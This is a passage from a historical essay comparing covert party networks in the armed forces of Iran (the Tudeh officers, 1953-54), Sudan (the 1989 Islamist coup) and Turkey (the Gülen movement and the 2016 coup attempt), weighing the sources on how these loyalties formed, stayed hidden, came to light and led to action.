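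The network's intelligence was excellent. Behrooz finds that the party suspected preparations for a coup by March 1953 and was certain eight days before the first attempt. It warned Mosaddegh on 15 August. Colonel Nasiri of the Imperial Guard then came to Mosaddegh's house with a royal decree dismissing him, and Mosaddegh's guards arrested the colonel. A Tudeh lieutenant named Shojaiyan helped them on his own initiative. The shah fled the country, and the coup seemed to have failed.

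The officers had also prepared to fight. In the winter of 1953 the party had ordered the creation of "vanguard cells" of experienced members, who worked closely with the Military Organisation. One officer recalled that the organisation had identified key installations, arms depots and command centres in Tehran for the cells to attack if anyone attempted a coup. The leadership disbanded the cells before August. According to the CIA's *Information Report Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, the party instructed members to be ready to "protect" Mosaddegh's government because it did not yet think conditions were favourable for taking power itself.

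Over the next three days the party's supporters hurt Mosaddegh more than they helped him. On 17 August the Tudeh called for a republic and sent its members to demonstrate. CIA agents were already paying crowds to pose as communists and pull down the shah's statues, and real Tudeh supporters joined in without knowing who had organised the crowds. The alarmed government sent the army to clear the streets. Soldiers arrested many Tudeh activists and Mosaddegh's supporters went home, leaving the streets to troops hostile to him.

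On the morning of 19 August some of the party's leaders proposed demonstrations and a national strike. The others wanted to postpone the decision until they had Mosaddegh's agreement, but by the afternoon he had fallen.

Historians disagree about why the Military Organisation did not act. Ervand Abrahamian, whose argument Behrooz summarises, emphasises the hostility between the Tudeh and Mosaddegh's coalition but gives more weight to the officers' postings. Of the 243 members stationed in Tehran on 19 August, only three or four served in the Imperial Guard, the unit the plotters were counting on, and most of the rest had no troops to command. Abrahamian thinks these doctors, cadets and bridge builders could not have beaten tanks, but could have handed out weapons to party members and influenced ordinary soldiers.

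Former members have described a stronger network. Kianouri said that party members commanded a battalion from Hamadan, which the plotters had brought to Tehran for the coup, and a company at Chalus. Either officer could have armed the party, and Kianouri estimated that six thousand members of the party and its youth wing were available in the capital. If he was right about Hamadan, some of the troops that overthrew Mosaddegh were under a Tudeh officer who had no orders to oppose the coup. But Kianouri spent years blaming his rivals for the defeat, and a stronger network made their failure look worse. Behrooz told IranWire that Kianouri's memoirs are dishonest about his own attitude to Mosaddegh.

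Another explanation comes from the historian Sepehr Zabih, who argued that the party could have resisted but misread the Soviet Union's general guidelines. The Soviets had stated that the middle classes had abandoned democracy, and the party's hardliners took this as a reason to attack nationalists like Mosaddegh. Behrooz agrees that the party misread the guidelines but doubts that Soviet orders held it back in August. Stalin had died in March, and his successors were fighting among themselves. The Soviet Union did not control the party day to day before the coup, and Behrooz thinks the party suffered from too little Soviet guidance at that point.

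His own explanation is that the party's leaders had paralysed one another. Most of them were in exile, and a five-man executive committee ran the party inside Iran. Moderates had the majority, but Kianouri's faction controlled the Tehran organisation and had influence with the officers. Four letters from the committee to the exiled leaders survive from the months after the coup. In one, three members complain that Kianouri called a colleague a thief and a spy, and told others that their wives, mothers or brothers were spies. In his own letter, Kianouri claimed that in the year before the coup the committee had spent 90 per cent of its time on petty personal matters.

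These letters are partisan, since each side wanted the exiles' support, but both sides agree that the committee could not work. Outsiders heard much the same at the time. *Situation in the Tudeh Party* (Norouzi, 2022) reproduces a January 1954 CIA memorandum in which a local party official admits to a gap between the Central Committee and the Tehran committee and blames it on the imperialists.

The officers' postings explain why a Tudeh counter-coup would probably have failed, but not why nobody attempted a strike, a roadblock or a raid on an arms depot. Behrooz explains this inaction more convincingly. The leaders of the Military Organisation told the party they were ready to act, and he believes they would not have moved without its consent. The memory of Khorasan may also have restrained them, since the last officers who tried to force the party to act had died disowned.

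Complacency also contributed. The party had survived the ban of 1949, and some of its leaders apparently expected to survive this too. According to Kianouri, the party had stored no weapons because it did not want Mosaddegh to think it was plotting against him.

### The suitcase and the booklets

After the coup the party finally began to prepare for armed resistance. In September 1953 it set up a command of three party leaders and three officers to train two thousand members and start a guerrilla war alongside the Qashqai, a powerful tribe. The Qashqai chiefs refused, and the officers could not get enough arms.

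The New Zealand Press Association's *Communists in Persia* reported that in October 1953 the authorities found the Tudeh's underground headquarters and archives in Tehran, which showed that the party had people in the army, navy and air force. Yet the Military Organisation survived for another ten months, so the authorities evidently knew that it existed before they knew who was in it.

On 12 August 1954 Colonel Sepahpur, of the Tehran military governor's staff, ran into an old acquaintance in the street. According to Time, this was Abbasi, a former captain with a limp, who said he was on his way to the doctor. Sepahpur knew that Abbasi had worked behind the scenes for the Tudeh, and he thought the suitcase Abbasi was carrying looked heavy for a sick man. He took hold of it. It contained a plan of the shah's summer palace, the timetable of its guards, and papers in three codes.

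The organisation had therefore entrusted its papers to someone whom the military authorities already knew as a communist. Its leaders then made a worse mistake by relying on Abbasi's silence. He was one of the oldest members and knew the key people. He held out under torture until 24 August, while the party and the officers knew that he was weakening. Those twelve days were long enough to hide people and to move or burn the booklets, but Rouzbeh insisted that Abbasi would never talk, and the others believed him.

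Judat collected the booklets from the officers for the executive committee after Abbasi's arrest, then gave them back just before the arrests began. A surviving member, Lieutenant Amu'i, blamed factional jealousy, because whoever held the booklets gained standing in the party and neither side wanted the other to have them.

When Abbasi broke, he gave the names and addresses of the organisation's leaders. The police arrested Mobasheri and found the booklets. Time reported that he tried to cut an artery with a rusty nail when they arrested him. Accounts differ on how the booklets were decoded. Time reported that cryptographers solved two of the codes on 30 August, and that two colonels working in twelve-hour shifts solved the third, which was trigonometric, on 3 September. Behrooz writes that Mobasheri eventually gave up the key. Behrooz's version is more likely, because Time's story appeared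 while the government still censored the news and doesn't mention torture. The colonels may have made some progress before Mobasheri talked.

Within weeks the government announced the arrest of 400 officers. By the time of the first executions, Time's *The Nation Is Victorious* put the number of arrests at 612. It described ten condemned men, nine of them officers, who expected the shah to reprieve them because Iranian governments did not usually kill their defeated opponents. The courts tried 466 military men. Of these, 27 were executed, among them Siamak in October 1954 and Rouzbeh, who had escaped the round-up, in 1958. Another 144 were sentenced to life, 119 to fifteen years and 79 to ten years. Some accounts give a higher number of executions, and Encyclopaedia Iranica gives only the phrase "dozens of officers".

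Time added that some of the most useful informants were not communists but supporters of Mosaddegh who thought they had merely joined a plot against the new government. If so, they knowingly deceived the army, while the network deceived them about whom they served.

The government also claimed that the network was ready to kill the shah and start a rebellion. The palace plan in the suitcase gives this some support, and the party had been discussing guerrilla war. But a member of the network was responsible for the shah's safety for more than a year, and the shah was not harmed.

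### Sudan: the party behind the coup of 1989

Sudanese parties had cultivated officers for decades. Communist officers took power in July 1971, but the president, Jaafar Nimeiri, recovered it within days and executed their leaders. The Islamists, who had grown out of the Muslim Brotherhood, tried to overthrow Nimeiri from outside in 1976 by joining his other opponents in an armed raid on Khartoum, which also failed.

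Hassan al-Turabi, the Islamists' leader, made peace with Nimeiri in 1977 and later became his attorney general. The agreement let his movement work openly for years among students, bankers and civil servants, and gave it access to the army. Some of its student members became officers, and Islamist teachers gave religious courses to men already serving. These courses were legal and gave recruiters a good reason to talk to officers about their beliefs.

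After Nimeiri fell in 1985, Turabi founded the National Islamic Front, which came third in the 1986 election with 51 seats. It joined Prime Minister Sadiq al-Mahdi's coalition in 1988. In February 1989 the army's commanders demanded that al-Mahdi either equip them properly for the war against rebels in the south or make peace. He formed a new government without the Front and moved towards a settlement that would suspend Islamic law. By the end of June his ministers were preparing to meet the rebels within days.

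On the night of 29 June, troops under Brigadier Omar al-Bashir occupied the key buildings in Khartoum and arrested the politicians. Bashir announced a Revolutionary Command Council of fifteen officers and spoke of corruption, shortages and the neglected army. Many Sudanese, apparently including some of the soldiers who took part, assumed the generals were behind the coup, because the high command had publicly threatened the government four months earlier.

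The new rulers banned every party, including the Front, and sent Turabi to Kober prison, where they also held al-Mahdi and the leaders of the other main parties. Foreign governments had little reason to suspect that Turabi was in charge. Egypt had got on badly with al-Mahdi and would have feared an Islamist neighbour, but it took Bashir's men for ordinary nationalist officers and recognised them quickly.

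After he and Bashir fell out, Turabi said he had told Bashir to go to the palace as president while he himself went to prison. He repeated the account at length in interviews recorded for Al Jazeera in 2010 and broadcast after his death in 2016. By then he had a motive to remind people that Bashir owed him his position. But he was also admitting that he had helped destroy an elected government in which he had recently been a minister, which makes it less likely that he invented the story.

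Observers worked out most of this long before he confirmed it. Sudanese opponents of the Front were suspicious within weeks, because the council abandoned the peace settlement and kept Islamic law, as the Front had wanted. Turabi's deputy, Ali Osman Taha, remained free and linked the party to the officers. During 1990 the council purged the army and civil service, and Islamists took many vacant posts. By the end of that year diplomats and foreign journalists commonly described the government as the Front's. In 1991 Turabi, supposedly a private citizen, hosted a large international congress of Islamist and Arab nationalist movements in Khartoum.

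None of these signs would have been conclusive alone. A nationalist officer might have kept Islamic law to please the public, and a new ruler might have promoted Islamists because they had not served his enemies. The policies and appointments together were much harder to explain in these ways. By then the officers no longer needed to hide their loyalty, because they already controlled the army.

### Who could give the order

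In Tehran, a committee of five men who did not trust each other had the authority to use the officers. They had effectively left the decision to Mosaddegh, who was not a member of their party and had good reason to fear it. The committee waited for him and never gave the officers an order. Lieutenant Shojaiyan, the one Tudeh officer known to have made a difference that week, acted without orders.

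In Khartoum a small circle of civilians around Turabi could make the decision, and they had a common interest in acting before the government suspended Islamic law. Turabi said the movement decided to take power and the officers carried out the decision. The coup reduced his power to give the officers further orders, because Bashir now commanded the army as president. In December 1999 Bashir dissolved parliament, where Turabi was speaker, and drove him from power. Bashir lost power himself in 2019. Prosecutors later tried him and several of the Front's civilian leaders for the coup, and in 2022 he told the court that he took full responsibility for it.

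### How each loyalty began, hid, came to light and led to action

Siamak was a communist before he became a gendarmerie officer, but the network grew mainly by recruiting men who were already serving. Good service records helped members avoid suspicion, and at least one member ran the screening that was supposed to catch them. The authorities discovered Abbasi through a chance meeting, the leaders through torture, and the other members through the booklets. The members did not act as a group in August 1953 because they were waiting for an order from the party.

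The Sudanese Front recruited some officers as students, before they joined the army, and others during their service. Before the coup it used legal religious activity as cover, and afterwards the imprisonment of its leader, Turabi, helped conceal its role. No informer or captured list exposed it. Observers inferred its sponsorship from the new government's actions and appointments, and Turabi confirmed it only after he had lost power. The officers acted when the party decided to, as it was about to lose the laws it cared about most.

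## Turkey: the Gülen network and the coup attempt of July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but the attempt had failed by morning. Erdoğan blamed Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who had lived in Pennsylvania since the late 1990s and whose followers ran schools, newspapers and a bank. The government said that the movement had spent decades steering boys into military schools, and that those who became officers answered to civilian supervisors. Gülen denied any part in the coup attempt until his death in October 2024.

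If the government is right, this was a more elaborate covert officer network than those in Egypt, Iran or Sudan. It is also harder to assess, because the government controlled the interrogations and most of the press, and the movement's spokesmen were evasive about how it worked.

### Gülen's schools and followers

Gülen came from Erzurum, in eastern Turkey, and worked as an imam on the state payroll. He followed Said Nursi, a Kurdish religious thinker with millions of readers. Atatürk, the founder of the republic, had banned religious orders in 1925. According to *The good, the bad and the Gülenists*, a paper by the European Council on Foreign Relations, such groups survived by building underground networks and getting followers into government jobs, where they could ward off reprisals. Gülen's movement therefore had a defensive reason for secrecy long before it had much power.

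From the 1970s Gülen inspired small businessmen in Anatolia to pay for schools that taught an ordinary secular curriculum. He hoped to educate a "golden generation" that would eventually run the Turkish state. The movement later added dormitories, coaching centres for university entrance, newspapers, television stations and universities. ECFR puts its wealth in 2012 at $15 billion to $25 billion and the number of its schools at more than 1,000, in 170 countries. The Conversation's *Fethullah Gülen* puts the number of schools at 800. Many schools denied any formal tie to Gülen, so any count depends on whether one believes them.

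Membership was just as hard to determine. ECFR describes circles of loyalty, with sympathisers and donors on the outside and a core that decided what followers in state institutions should do. Someone who kept an account at the movement's bank and sent his daughter to one of its schools might have known nothing about that core.

Scholars were also slow to recognize the movement's political aims. *Turkey's July 15th Coup*, edited by Balci and Yavuz (2018), is the main academic book on the coup. In it, Hakan Yavuz divides the movement's history into three stages: a loose religious network, then an expansion into education and the media, then a parallel structure inside the state, which he dates from 2002. But in a review of the same title, Kubicek points out that Yavuz expressly rejected the idea that Gülen wanted political power in his own 2012 book on the movement. Some of the evidence Yavuz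 now uses was already public in 2012, and Kubicek wishes he had explained what he missed.

### How the movement recruited officers

Former members say recruitment began at school. Pupils from the movement's schools, and other students the movement had noticed, met in flats known as *ışık evleri*, "houses of light", to pray and listen to recordings of Gülen's sermons. An older student or graduate, the *abi* or "elder brother", led each group. He helped the younger students with their classes and later with housing, jobs and finding a wife, and he expected obedience and discretion in return. ECFR reports that students commonly chose their course of study with the *abi*, sometimes without involving their families.

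Many of these students went into the police and the judiciary. Turkey's interior minister claimed that by the end of 2013 sympathisers of the movement headed the police in 77 of the 81 provinces. He had a motive to exaggerate, since his government was by then fighting the movement. But journalists and defendants had complained for years about Gülenist police and prosecutors.

The army was harder to enter. It regularly expelled officers it suspected of religious activism, so a pious cadet had to appear secular. Prosecutors and former members describe officers who drank alcohol in company, skipped the Ramadan fast when colleagues might notice and prayed in secret, while their wives went without headscarves. The movement called this *tedbir* (precaution). *15 July Coup Attempt and the Parallel State Structure* (Mert 2016), the Turkish presidency's white paper on the coup, also accuses members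 of concealing who they were. Such an accusation is nearly impossible to disprove, because a secular officer would have behaved the same way.

Prosecutors also allege that the movement obtained the papers for military entrance examinations and gave them to chosen boys beforehand. Lieutenant Colonel Levent Türkkan, aide to the chief of the general staff, said in a statement leaked within days of the coup attempt that "brothers" had given him the entrance questions for a military high school the night before he sat the examination in 1989. He also admitted to bugging a previous chief of staff for the movement. But photographs of Türkkan in custody showed bruises and bandages, so his statement needs support from other evidence. If the papers did leak, the movement corrupted the army's first test of recruits, and its boys started their careers with better marks than they had earned.

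An officer's elder brother remained responsible for him after he took up his post. ECFR reports that members in sensitive institutions such as the military did not know the real name of the man they reported to. Above the brothers were "imams", a title that in this movement had little to do with leading prayers. Each province had one, and so did each important institution, including the air force. An institution's imam might work there or have no connection with it, but its Gülenist members were supposed to treat him as their superior whatever their official rank. Provincial imams reported regularly to Gülen.

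This arrangement was better protected than the Tudeh's. The Iranian officers had a committee and a written list, so one captured man could expose hundreds. A Turkish officer who reported to a civilian under a false name could give away very little, but he had no easy way to check that his orders came from the leadership.

Critics who think Gülen planned all this cite a sermon from the late 1990s. In it he told followers, "You must move in the veins of the system, without anyone noticing your existence". He told them to wait until they had reached all the centres of power, because acting earlier would be like breaking an egg before it was ready to hatch. Gülen said someone had manipulated the recording. The sermon fits what his followers did in the police and courts, but in it he also advised patience, and by July 2016 his followers were losing their positions in the state.

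Reynolds (2016), in *Damaging Democracy*, describes the network's whole history as a decades-long effort to capture the Turkish state from within. This is easier to show for the police and courts than for the army, where most testimony about recruitment comes from people under arrest. David Tittensor, who has studied the movement's secrecy, objects in Balci and Yavuz's volume that the army's earlier purges would have left few Gülenists near the top.

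### From alliance to open conflict

The movement's growth depended on a political ally, Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP), which came to power in 2002 and faced hostile generals and judges. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) report in *Turkey: How the Coup Failed* that in 2004 the National Security Council, through which the military influenced policy, formally identified the Gülen movement as a threat to the state. The council cited intelligence reports, leaked sermons and former members. The AKP set the council's recommendations aside for years because it needed the movement's educated people and shared its enemies. The government thus chose not to act on the kind of warning that King Farouk's government did not have until the last week before its overthrow.

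Between 2007 and 2013, Gülenist police and prosecutors jailed hundreds of officers in the Ergenekon and Sledgehammer trials, which relied on forged evidence. This opened up senior posts. According to Esen and Gumuscu, almost half the brigadiers who later took part in the coup attempt were promoted to that rank after 2013. The alliance between Erdoğan and the movement had broken down by then. In 2012, prosecutors close to the movement tried to question Hakan Fidan, the head of the National Intelligence Organisation (MIT), and Erdoğan had parliament change the law overnight to protect him. In December 2013, recordings appeared online that implicated Erdoğan's family and ministers in corruption. Stein (2017), in *Take to the Streets*, writes that Gülenist policemen had secretly recorded these men for 21 months.

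From early 2014 the government removed suspected Gülenists from the police and compiled lists of others. It designated the movement a terrorist organisation in May 2016. The armed forces were next, and the Supreme Military Council, which decides on promotions and retirements, was due to meet in August. In March 2016 the news site Oda TV, whose journalists Gülenist prosecutors had once pursued, predicted that the movement would have to act before that meeting.

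### The afternoon of 15 July

Much of the chronology comes from plotters' messages found on a captured phone, surveillance footage and tracked flights. The chronology is much less detailed for the hours before nine in the evening.

Deniz Aldemir, a helicopter pilot, said in leaked testimony that he sat through a two-hour briefing that morning, which the army commander, General Salih Zeki Çolak, also attended. Aldemir then moved transport and attack helicopters to Akıncı, an air base outside Ankara, and delivered a ton of ammunition there.

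At 2.45 p.m. an army major, whom the Turkish authorities identified only as O.K., told MIT that something was about to happen. Stein describes this as a warning of a coup, but in most Turkish accounts the major, a helicopter pilot, spoke more narrowly of a plan to seize Fidan that night. The difference matters because a plot to kidnap one official would not obviously require the government to alert every garrison.

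Fidan called the chief of the general staff, General Hulusi Akar, who sent Çolak to look into the tip. MIT also contacted Erdoğan's security detail. At about 7 p.m. Akar ordered the closure of Turkish airspace, but he did not confine soldiers to barracks, and critics have faulted him for it ever since. He said later that he took the tip seriously but didn't think a coup was a serious possibility. Stein doubts that a confinement order would have helped, since the plotters were already ignoring the airspace order.

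No one has properly explained this part of the day. Erdoğan has given different times for when he learned of the plot, about 4 p.m. and about 8 p.m., and has also said that he heard of it from his brother-in-law. The lack of a clear account has encouraged theories that he knew all along, or that the government spent the afternoon bargaining with the plotters.

According to prosecutors, the plotters planned to start at 3 a.m. on 16 July, when the streets would be empty and most of the government asleep. They guessed that someone had given them away and moved the start to 8.30 the previous evening. Akar thinks his precautions may have forced this change. Stein adds that the change could explain why some of that night's operations were precise and others disorganized.

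### The coup by the clock

Officers at general staff headquarters took Akar prisoner that evening. In the usual account, his aide Türkkan drew a pistol on him, asked him to lead the coup, and choked him with a belt when he refused. Cameras filmed soldiers taking Akar out of the building, and a helicopter flew him to Akıncı, the coup's headquarters.

At 9.15 p.m. the plotters in Istanbul set up a WhatsApp group to coordinate their units. At 9.30 Brigadier General Mehmet Partigöç began sending orders from general staff headquarters to commands across the country. Just before ten, army trucks blocked the first of the bridges over the Bosphorus. Within half an hour F-16s were flying low over Ankara. Other units targeted Istanbul's airports and the satellite and telecommunications centres.

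The plan extended beyond Ankara and Istanbul. At least two tanker aircraft from Incirlik, in the south, supported the jets. Eight transport planes loaded with weapons flew east from Kayseri to Malatya, where they were to collect up to 5,000 gendarmes, reportedly using a forged order, and bring them to Ankara. Three special forces teams flew from Çiğli, near İzmir, towards the resort of Marmaris, where Erdoğan was on holiday.

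At about 11 p.m. the prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, announced on television that a group in the army was attempting an insurrection. Soldiers had meanwhile taken the state broadcaster, TRT, and they had a statement read out in the name of a "Peace at Home Council". The words "peace at home" come from Atatürk. In the statement, they promised to restore the rule of law, fight corruption and write a new constitution, but did not name any of the council's members.

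Just after midnight Erdoğan appeared on the private channel CNN Türk by video call, on a phone held up to the camera. He blamed a Gülenist minority in the army and asked people to go to the squares and the airport. Stein thought he looked frightened. The soldiers raided the station soon afterwards, too late to stop his appeal. CNN Türk belonged to a media group that the AKP had often harassed, so the broadcast reached many viewers who disliked the president.

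The AKP had already begun to mobilise. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, party officials told Esen and Gumuscu's sources that they had contacted 105,000 members within half an hour of the first news, and thousands of people blocked the gate of the local barracks so its tanks never left. The state's religious directorate had imams in more than 86,000 mosques recite a prayer usually reserved for funerals. Local authorities parked about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers across roads and landing sites in Istanbul.

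The plotters telephoned two opposition parties and told them the army was acting on orders from its chain of command. Both parties condemned the coup anyway, and so did the pro-Kurdish party, which the plotters had not called.

As the crowds grew, the plotters' commanders authorised force. Jets bombed the parliament while deputies were meeting inside. Helicopters attacked MIT's headquarters, where the defenders fired anti-aircraft missiles, and aircraft struck the police special forces base at Gölbaşı. Soldiers on the Bosphorus bridge shot at civilians. In Marmaris the special forces teams reached Erdoğan's hotel after he had left.

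Most of the army never joined the coup. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, noticed that Partigöç's messages broke the usual protocol. He tried and failed to reach Akar, then contacted Erdoğan and told him to fly to Istanbul, where loyal troops would protect him. During the flight, an F-16 flown by a plotter apparently locked on to the president's plane, but the pilot mistook it for a scheduled airliner. At special forces headquarters in Ankara, a sergeant major named Ömer Halisdemir shot dead Brigadier General Semih Terzi, who had come to take command, and was then killed. Some police units had sworn allegiance to the plotters because they thought they had no choice, but switched back when they saw the crowds.

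According to Stein, the coup began to fail about two hours after the trucks reached the bridge. By early morning hundreds of soldiers were surrendering, and troops freed Akar from Akıncı.

### Soldiers, aircraft and dead

The armed forces announced that 8,651 of their personnel, about 1.5 per cent of the total, had taken part in the coup attempt. *Understanding the July 2016 Military Coup* (Kardas and Balci, 2019) gives the same figure, along with 35 fighter jets, 37 helicopters, 246 tanks and three ships. The general staff's announcement counted 246 armoured vehicles, including 74 tanks, and 35 aircraft, including 24 combat planes, so the article probably overstates the numbers of tanks and fighter jets. Some of the 8,651 did not know they were taking part in a coup. Jenkins (2017) writes in *Myths and Mysteries* that officers told young conscripts and cadets they were going on an exercise,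 and that Erdoğan's supporters later lynched some of them.

The share of generals was far higher. Of Turkey's 358 generals and admirals, Esen and Gumuscu count 151 arrested and Kardas and Balci count 171, while Stein cites a government figure of 120 participants. Stein infers that at least a third of the generals took up arms, but this doesn't follow, because a general on a list of suspects may have joined the coup, belonged to the movement without joining the coup, or done neither.

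Estimates of the number killed differ less. In 2016 the Presidency of the Republic of Turkey reported 240 dead and 2,195 injured, and Esen and Gumuscu break the 240 down into 173 civilians, 62 police officers and five soldiers who resisted. The total rose as people died of their wounds. The European Parliament's *2016 Commission report on Turkey* gives 248, Daily Sabah's *UK politicians say FETÖ behind coup attempt 'without any question'* (2017) gives 249, and Turkish officials have since usually given 251. Stein describes the 248 as civilians, which must be a mistake, since the figure includes police and soldiers. He gives 24 dead on the plotters' side, while Yıldırım said 36 and Dündar announced 104 on the morning after.

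### The case against Gülen

The government accused Gülen before anyone knew who most of the officers were. Jenkins calls this an assumption rather than a deduction. That is a fair criticism of the government's reasoning, though the conclusion could still be correct.

The evidence linking Gülen most directly to the coup attempt was Akar's statement to prosecutors that Hakan Evrim, an air force brigadier, had offered to put him in touch with "our opinion leader Fethullah Gülen". Evrim denied this, saying he had offered to call any party leaders, campaigners or opinion leaders Akar wished to talk to. Jenkins finds Evrim's version more logical, because Gülen's followers call him *hocaefendi*, roughly "esteemed teacher", and because a call from Gülen would only persuade someone who already admired him. Stein reports another version, in which the plotter grew exasperated and phoned Gülen. Akar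 may well have heard something like what he reported, but the claim rests on one conversation that each man had reason to describe in his own favour.

On the morning after the coup attempt, soldiers and police detained Adil Öksüz, a civilian theology lecturer, near Akıncı air base. Prosecutors describe him as the movement's imam for the air force. He and Kemal Batmaz, a businessman also caught near the base, had flown to the United States on 11 July and returned two days later. Both said they were near the base to look at land. A judge released Öksüz, and he vanished. Stein attributes the release to a Gülenist in the judiciary.

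It is very hard to think of an innocent reason for Öksüz, a theology lecturer, and his travelling companion to be beside the coup's headquarters at dawn. Their presence is the best evidence that the movement's civilian supervisors took part in the operation, but it does not show what Öksüz did in America or whether he saw Gülen there.

An anonymous witness whom prosecutors called "Şapka", or "Hat", claimed that he had spent three days in a villa in Ankara in early July while about ten senior officers planned the coup under Öksüz's direction. Jenkins distrusts him because almost everything he said had already appeared in the press, including the officers' names and Öksüz's trip. He also said nothing about what the plotters meant to do once they had won, though they could hardly have avoided discussing it in three days.

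Several officers confessed to being Gülenists, but some later withdrew their statements. Interrogators had denied many suspects lawyers and beaten some of them. Six months after the coup attempt, Jenkins noted that nobody had confessed to organising it, only to joining once it had begun. Among the leaked statements, denials of any link to the movement far outnumbered admissions.

In *Turkey's July 15th Coup*, edited by Balci and Yavuz, Yavuz and Rasim Koç argue that this evidence is convincing when taken together. They also cite links between the main generals and senior members of the movement, and contacts between some of the plotters and Gülen in the days before the coup. They conclude that Gülen's core followers carried out the coup and could hardly have coordinated it without his involvement or advice. Marthinsen (2018), who had suspected that Erdoğan allowed the coup or was behind it,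 writes in another review of the book that it changed his mind.

Their inference about Gülen himself depends on how tightly he ran the movement. His followers told Jenkins and others that he gave only general direction. Jenkins replies that they were so devoted that one statement from him would have stopped the abuses in the courts, and he never made it. But followers that devoted might not have needed an order. Those who expected to lose their careers in August could have acted on what they thought he wanted, or on the word of an intermediary like Öksüz who claimed to speak for him.

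### Gülen's denial and the British inquiry

Gülen condemned the coup on the night it happened and again in the *New York Times* ten days later. He asked for an international investigation and promised to return to Turkey if it found him guilty. He acknowledged that some sympathisers might have taken part, but said that they would have betrayed his ideals. Turkey sent the United States 80 boxes of documents to support its case against him, but no American court ordered his extradition.

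His supporters have gone further. *July 15 A Genuine Attempt for a Synthetic Coup* (2020), published by the Alliance for Shared Values, an American organisation linked to the movement, refers to "what appeared to be a military coup attempt". The suggestion that Erdoğan staged it is weak. A helicopter attacked the intelligence service that was supposedly in on the plan, and Jenkins observes that the government's response was as chaotic as the coup. Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, leader of the main opposition party, the CHP, spoke instead of a "controlled coup", meaning that the government knew of the plot and let it go ahead. But *The Evidence Against Fetullah Gülen Behind Coup Attempt*, published by SETA, a think tank close to the AKP, correctly points out that his party never denied that Gülenists carried it out.

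In March 2017, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee published *The UK's relations with Turkey*, the most careful official assessment from outside Turkey. The committee found evidence that individual Gülenists had taken part, most of it anecdotal or circumstantial and some of it from confessions and informants, but called the evidence about the organisation and its leader inconclusive. At the time, neither the British nor the Turkish government could name anyone a court had convicted for the coup attempt.

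The committee also had doubts about the movement's nature and motives. The movement's representatives gave evidence in public, which Wired-GOV's *Repression or recovery* (2017), the committee's press notice, describes as a rare event, but their answers did not settle those doubts. The committee also thought that officers who opposed the AKP on secular grounds, or who wanted to protect their own positions, had probably joined the coup attempt.

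Both sides claimed the report as a victory. Daily Sabah, a newspaper that supports the Turkish government, quoted the former foreign secretary Jack Straw, who was pleased that the committee had found the Gülenists involved. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group of exiled Turkish journalists, announced in *British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee* that Gülen was not responsible. The committee had not concluded that the organisation was guilty or that its leader was innocent.

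Intelligence services were also sceptical. Gotev's *UK Clears Gulenists Of Turkey's 'Coup' Accusations* reports that the head of German foreign intelligence saw no evidence of the movement's involvement, and that the EU's intelligence centre blamed a wide range of Erdoğan's opponents. Jenkins instead writes that the centre thought some of Gülen's followers probably took part but that Gülen was unlikely to be the mastermind, and that its document cited no concrete evidence. The New Arab's *UK: 'No evidence Turkey coup was organised by Gulen'* (2017) reports that the British minister Alan Duncan told the Foreign Affairs Committee that it was unclear how many of the soldiers involved had links to Gülen, and that there was no hard proof of Gülen's own involvement.

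### A wider coalition?

Many analysts who accept that Gülenists took part think they had help. Esen and Gumuscu cite a military analyst who judged that most of the plotters were Gülenists, joined by several secular and opportunist officers and by some lower ranks who were blackmailed or pressured. Stein notes that some officers admit taking part in the coup, and are even proud of it, but are furious at being called Gülenists. An officer who faces life in prison whatever he says gains little by admitting treason but denying that he belongs to a religious movement, though he might be protecting comrades.

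Stein also argues that the plot's spread across the country suggests that several factions took part. This argument is less persuasive, because a movement with supervisors for every service and province could also have reached bases all over the country.

Tittensor calls the claim that Gülenists acted alone a "convenient fiction" for the government. Yavuz rejects the theory that several factions took part, arguing that Gülenists would never have trusted secular officers, whom their allies in the courts had recently been jailing. But the plotters didn't need to trust everyone they used. They announced the coup in Atatürk's words and told others that the orders came from the top. A secular colonel who received what looked like a valid order from headquarters to act against a president he detested could have obeyed it without knowing who had planned the operation. Some of the men who deny being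 Gülenists may have served a Gülenist plot in good faith.

Turkish courts have since delivered the verdicts that the British committee found lacking. In June 2019 a court in Ankara gave 17 leading defendants 141 aggravated life sentences each, including Akın Öztürk, a former air force commander who said he had tried to stop the coup. In November 2020 the trial over events at the Akıncı air base ended with 337 life sentences, and the court convicted Batmaz and three other civilians as organisers. The judges heard far more evidence than any outside inquiry, including footage from the base. But the government had by then dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors, so an acquittal on the central question was unlikely.

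It is well established that committed Gülenists took part in the coup attempt, some of them in important roles. Civilians from the movement probably helped to direct it. It has not been proven that Gülen approved it, and his death removed the most likely source of an answer. The proportion of the officers involved who belonged to the movement is also unknown. The mass arrests have made it harder to find out, because the authorities treated participation in the coup as proof of membership and membership as proof of guilt.

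### How the loyalty began, hid, came to light and led to action

The officers whom the movement had raised became loyal to it as schoolboys, before they joined the army. If the examination story is true, the movement also chose which of them the army would accept. Background checks on a fourteen-year-old with good marks would have found little. Other officers seem to have joined the coup attempt because they disliked Erdoğan or believed an order was genuine.

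The officers hid by living like their secular colleagues and reporting individually to men outside the army. They also benefited because the government ignored a 2004 warning while the movement was useful to it.

The quarrel between the allies after 2012 did more to expose the movement than any counter-intelligence work, because the former partners knew roughly where to look. The plot itself came to light when a major went to the intelligence service, and then when the plotters made their first moves. Exposure was still far from complete in May 2025, when Istanbul prosecutors ordered the arrest of 63 serving members of the armed forces for alleged links to the movement.

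The plotters probably acted in July because a purge was due in August, and they chose the hour because they feared a leak. As in Cairo in 1952, officers who thought the government was about to remove them acted early, but in Ankara the government could still reach the public by telephone. Nobody has shown who gave the order to begin.

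## Turkey: how suspected members were identified, and the errors made

From the mid-1990s the Turkish army tried to identify Gülen's followers largely by signs of piety, such as a wife who wore a headscarf. ISDP's *Post-Putsch Narratives and Turkey’s Curious Coup*, an analysis by Gareth Jenkins for a Swedish research institute, describes stricter vetting of recruits, constant searches of the officer corps by military intelligence, and hundreds of expulsions. Members of the movement knew to hide signs of piety, but devout officers outside it had less reason to, so the army probably expelled many of them while missing some of Gülen's followers.

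Later searches for disloyal officers relied on computer files, phone records and a scoring spreadsheet instead of headscarves. They reached far more people and produced different kinds of errors.

### The Sledgehammer documents

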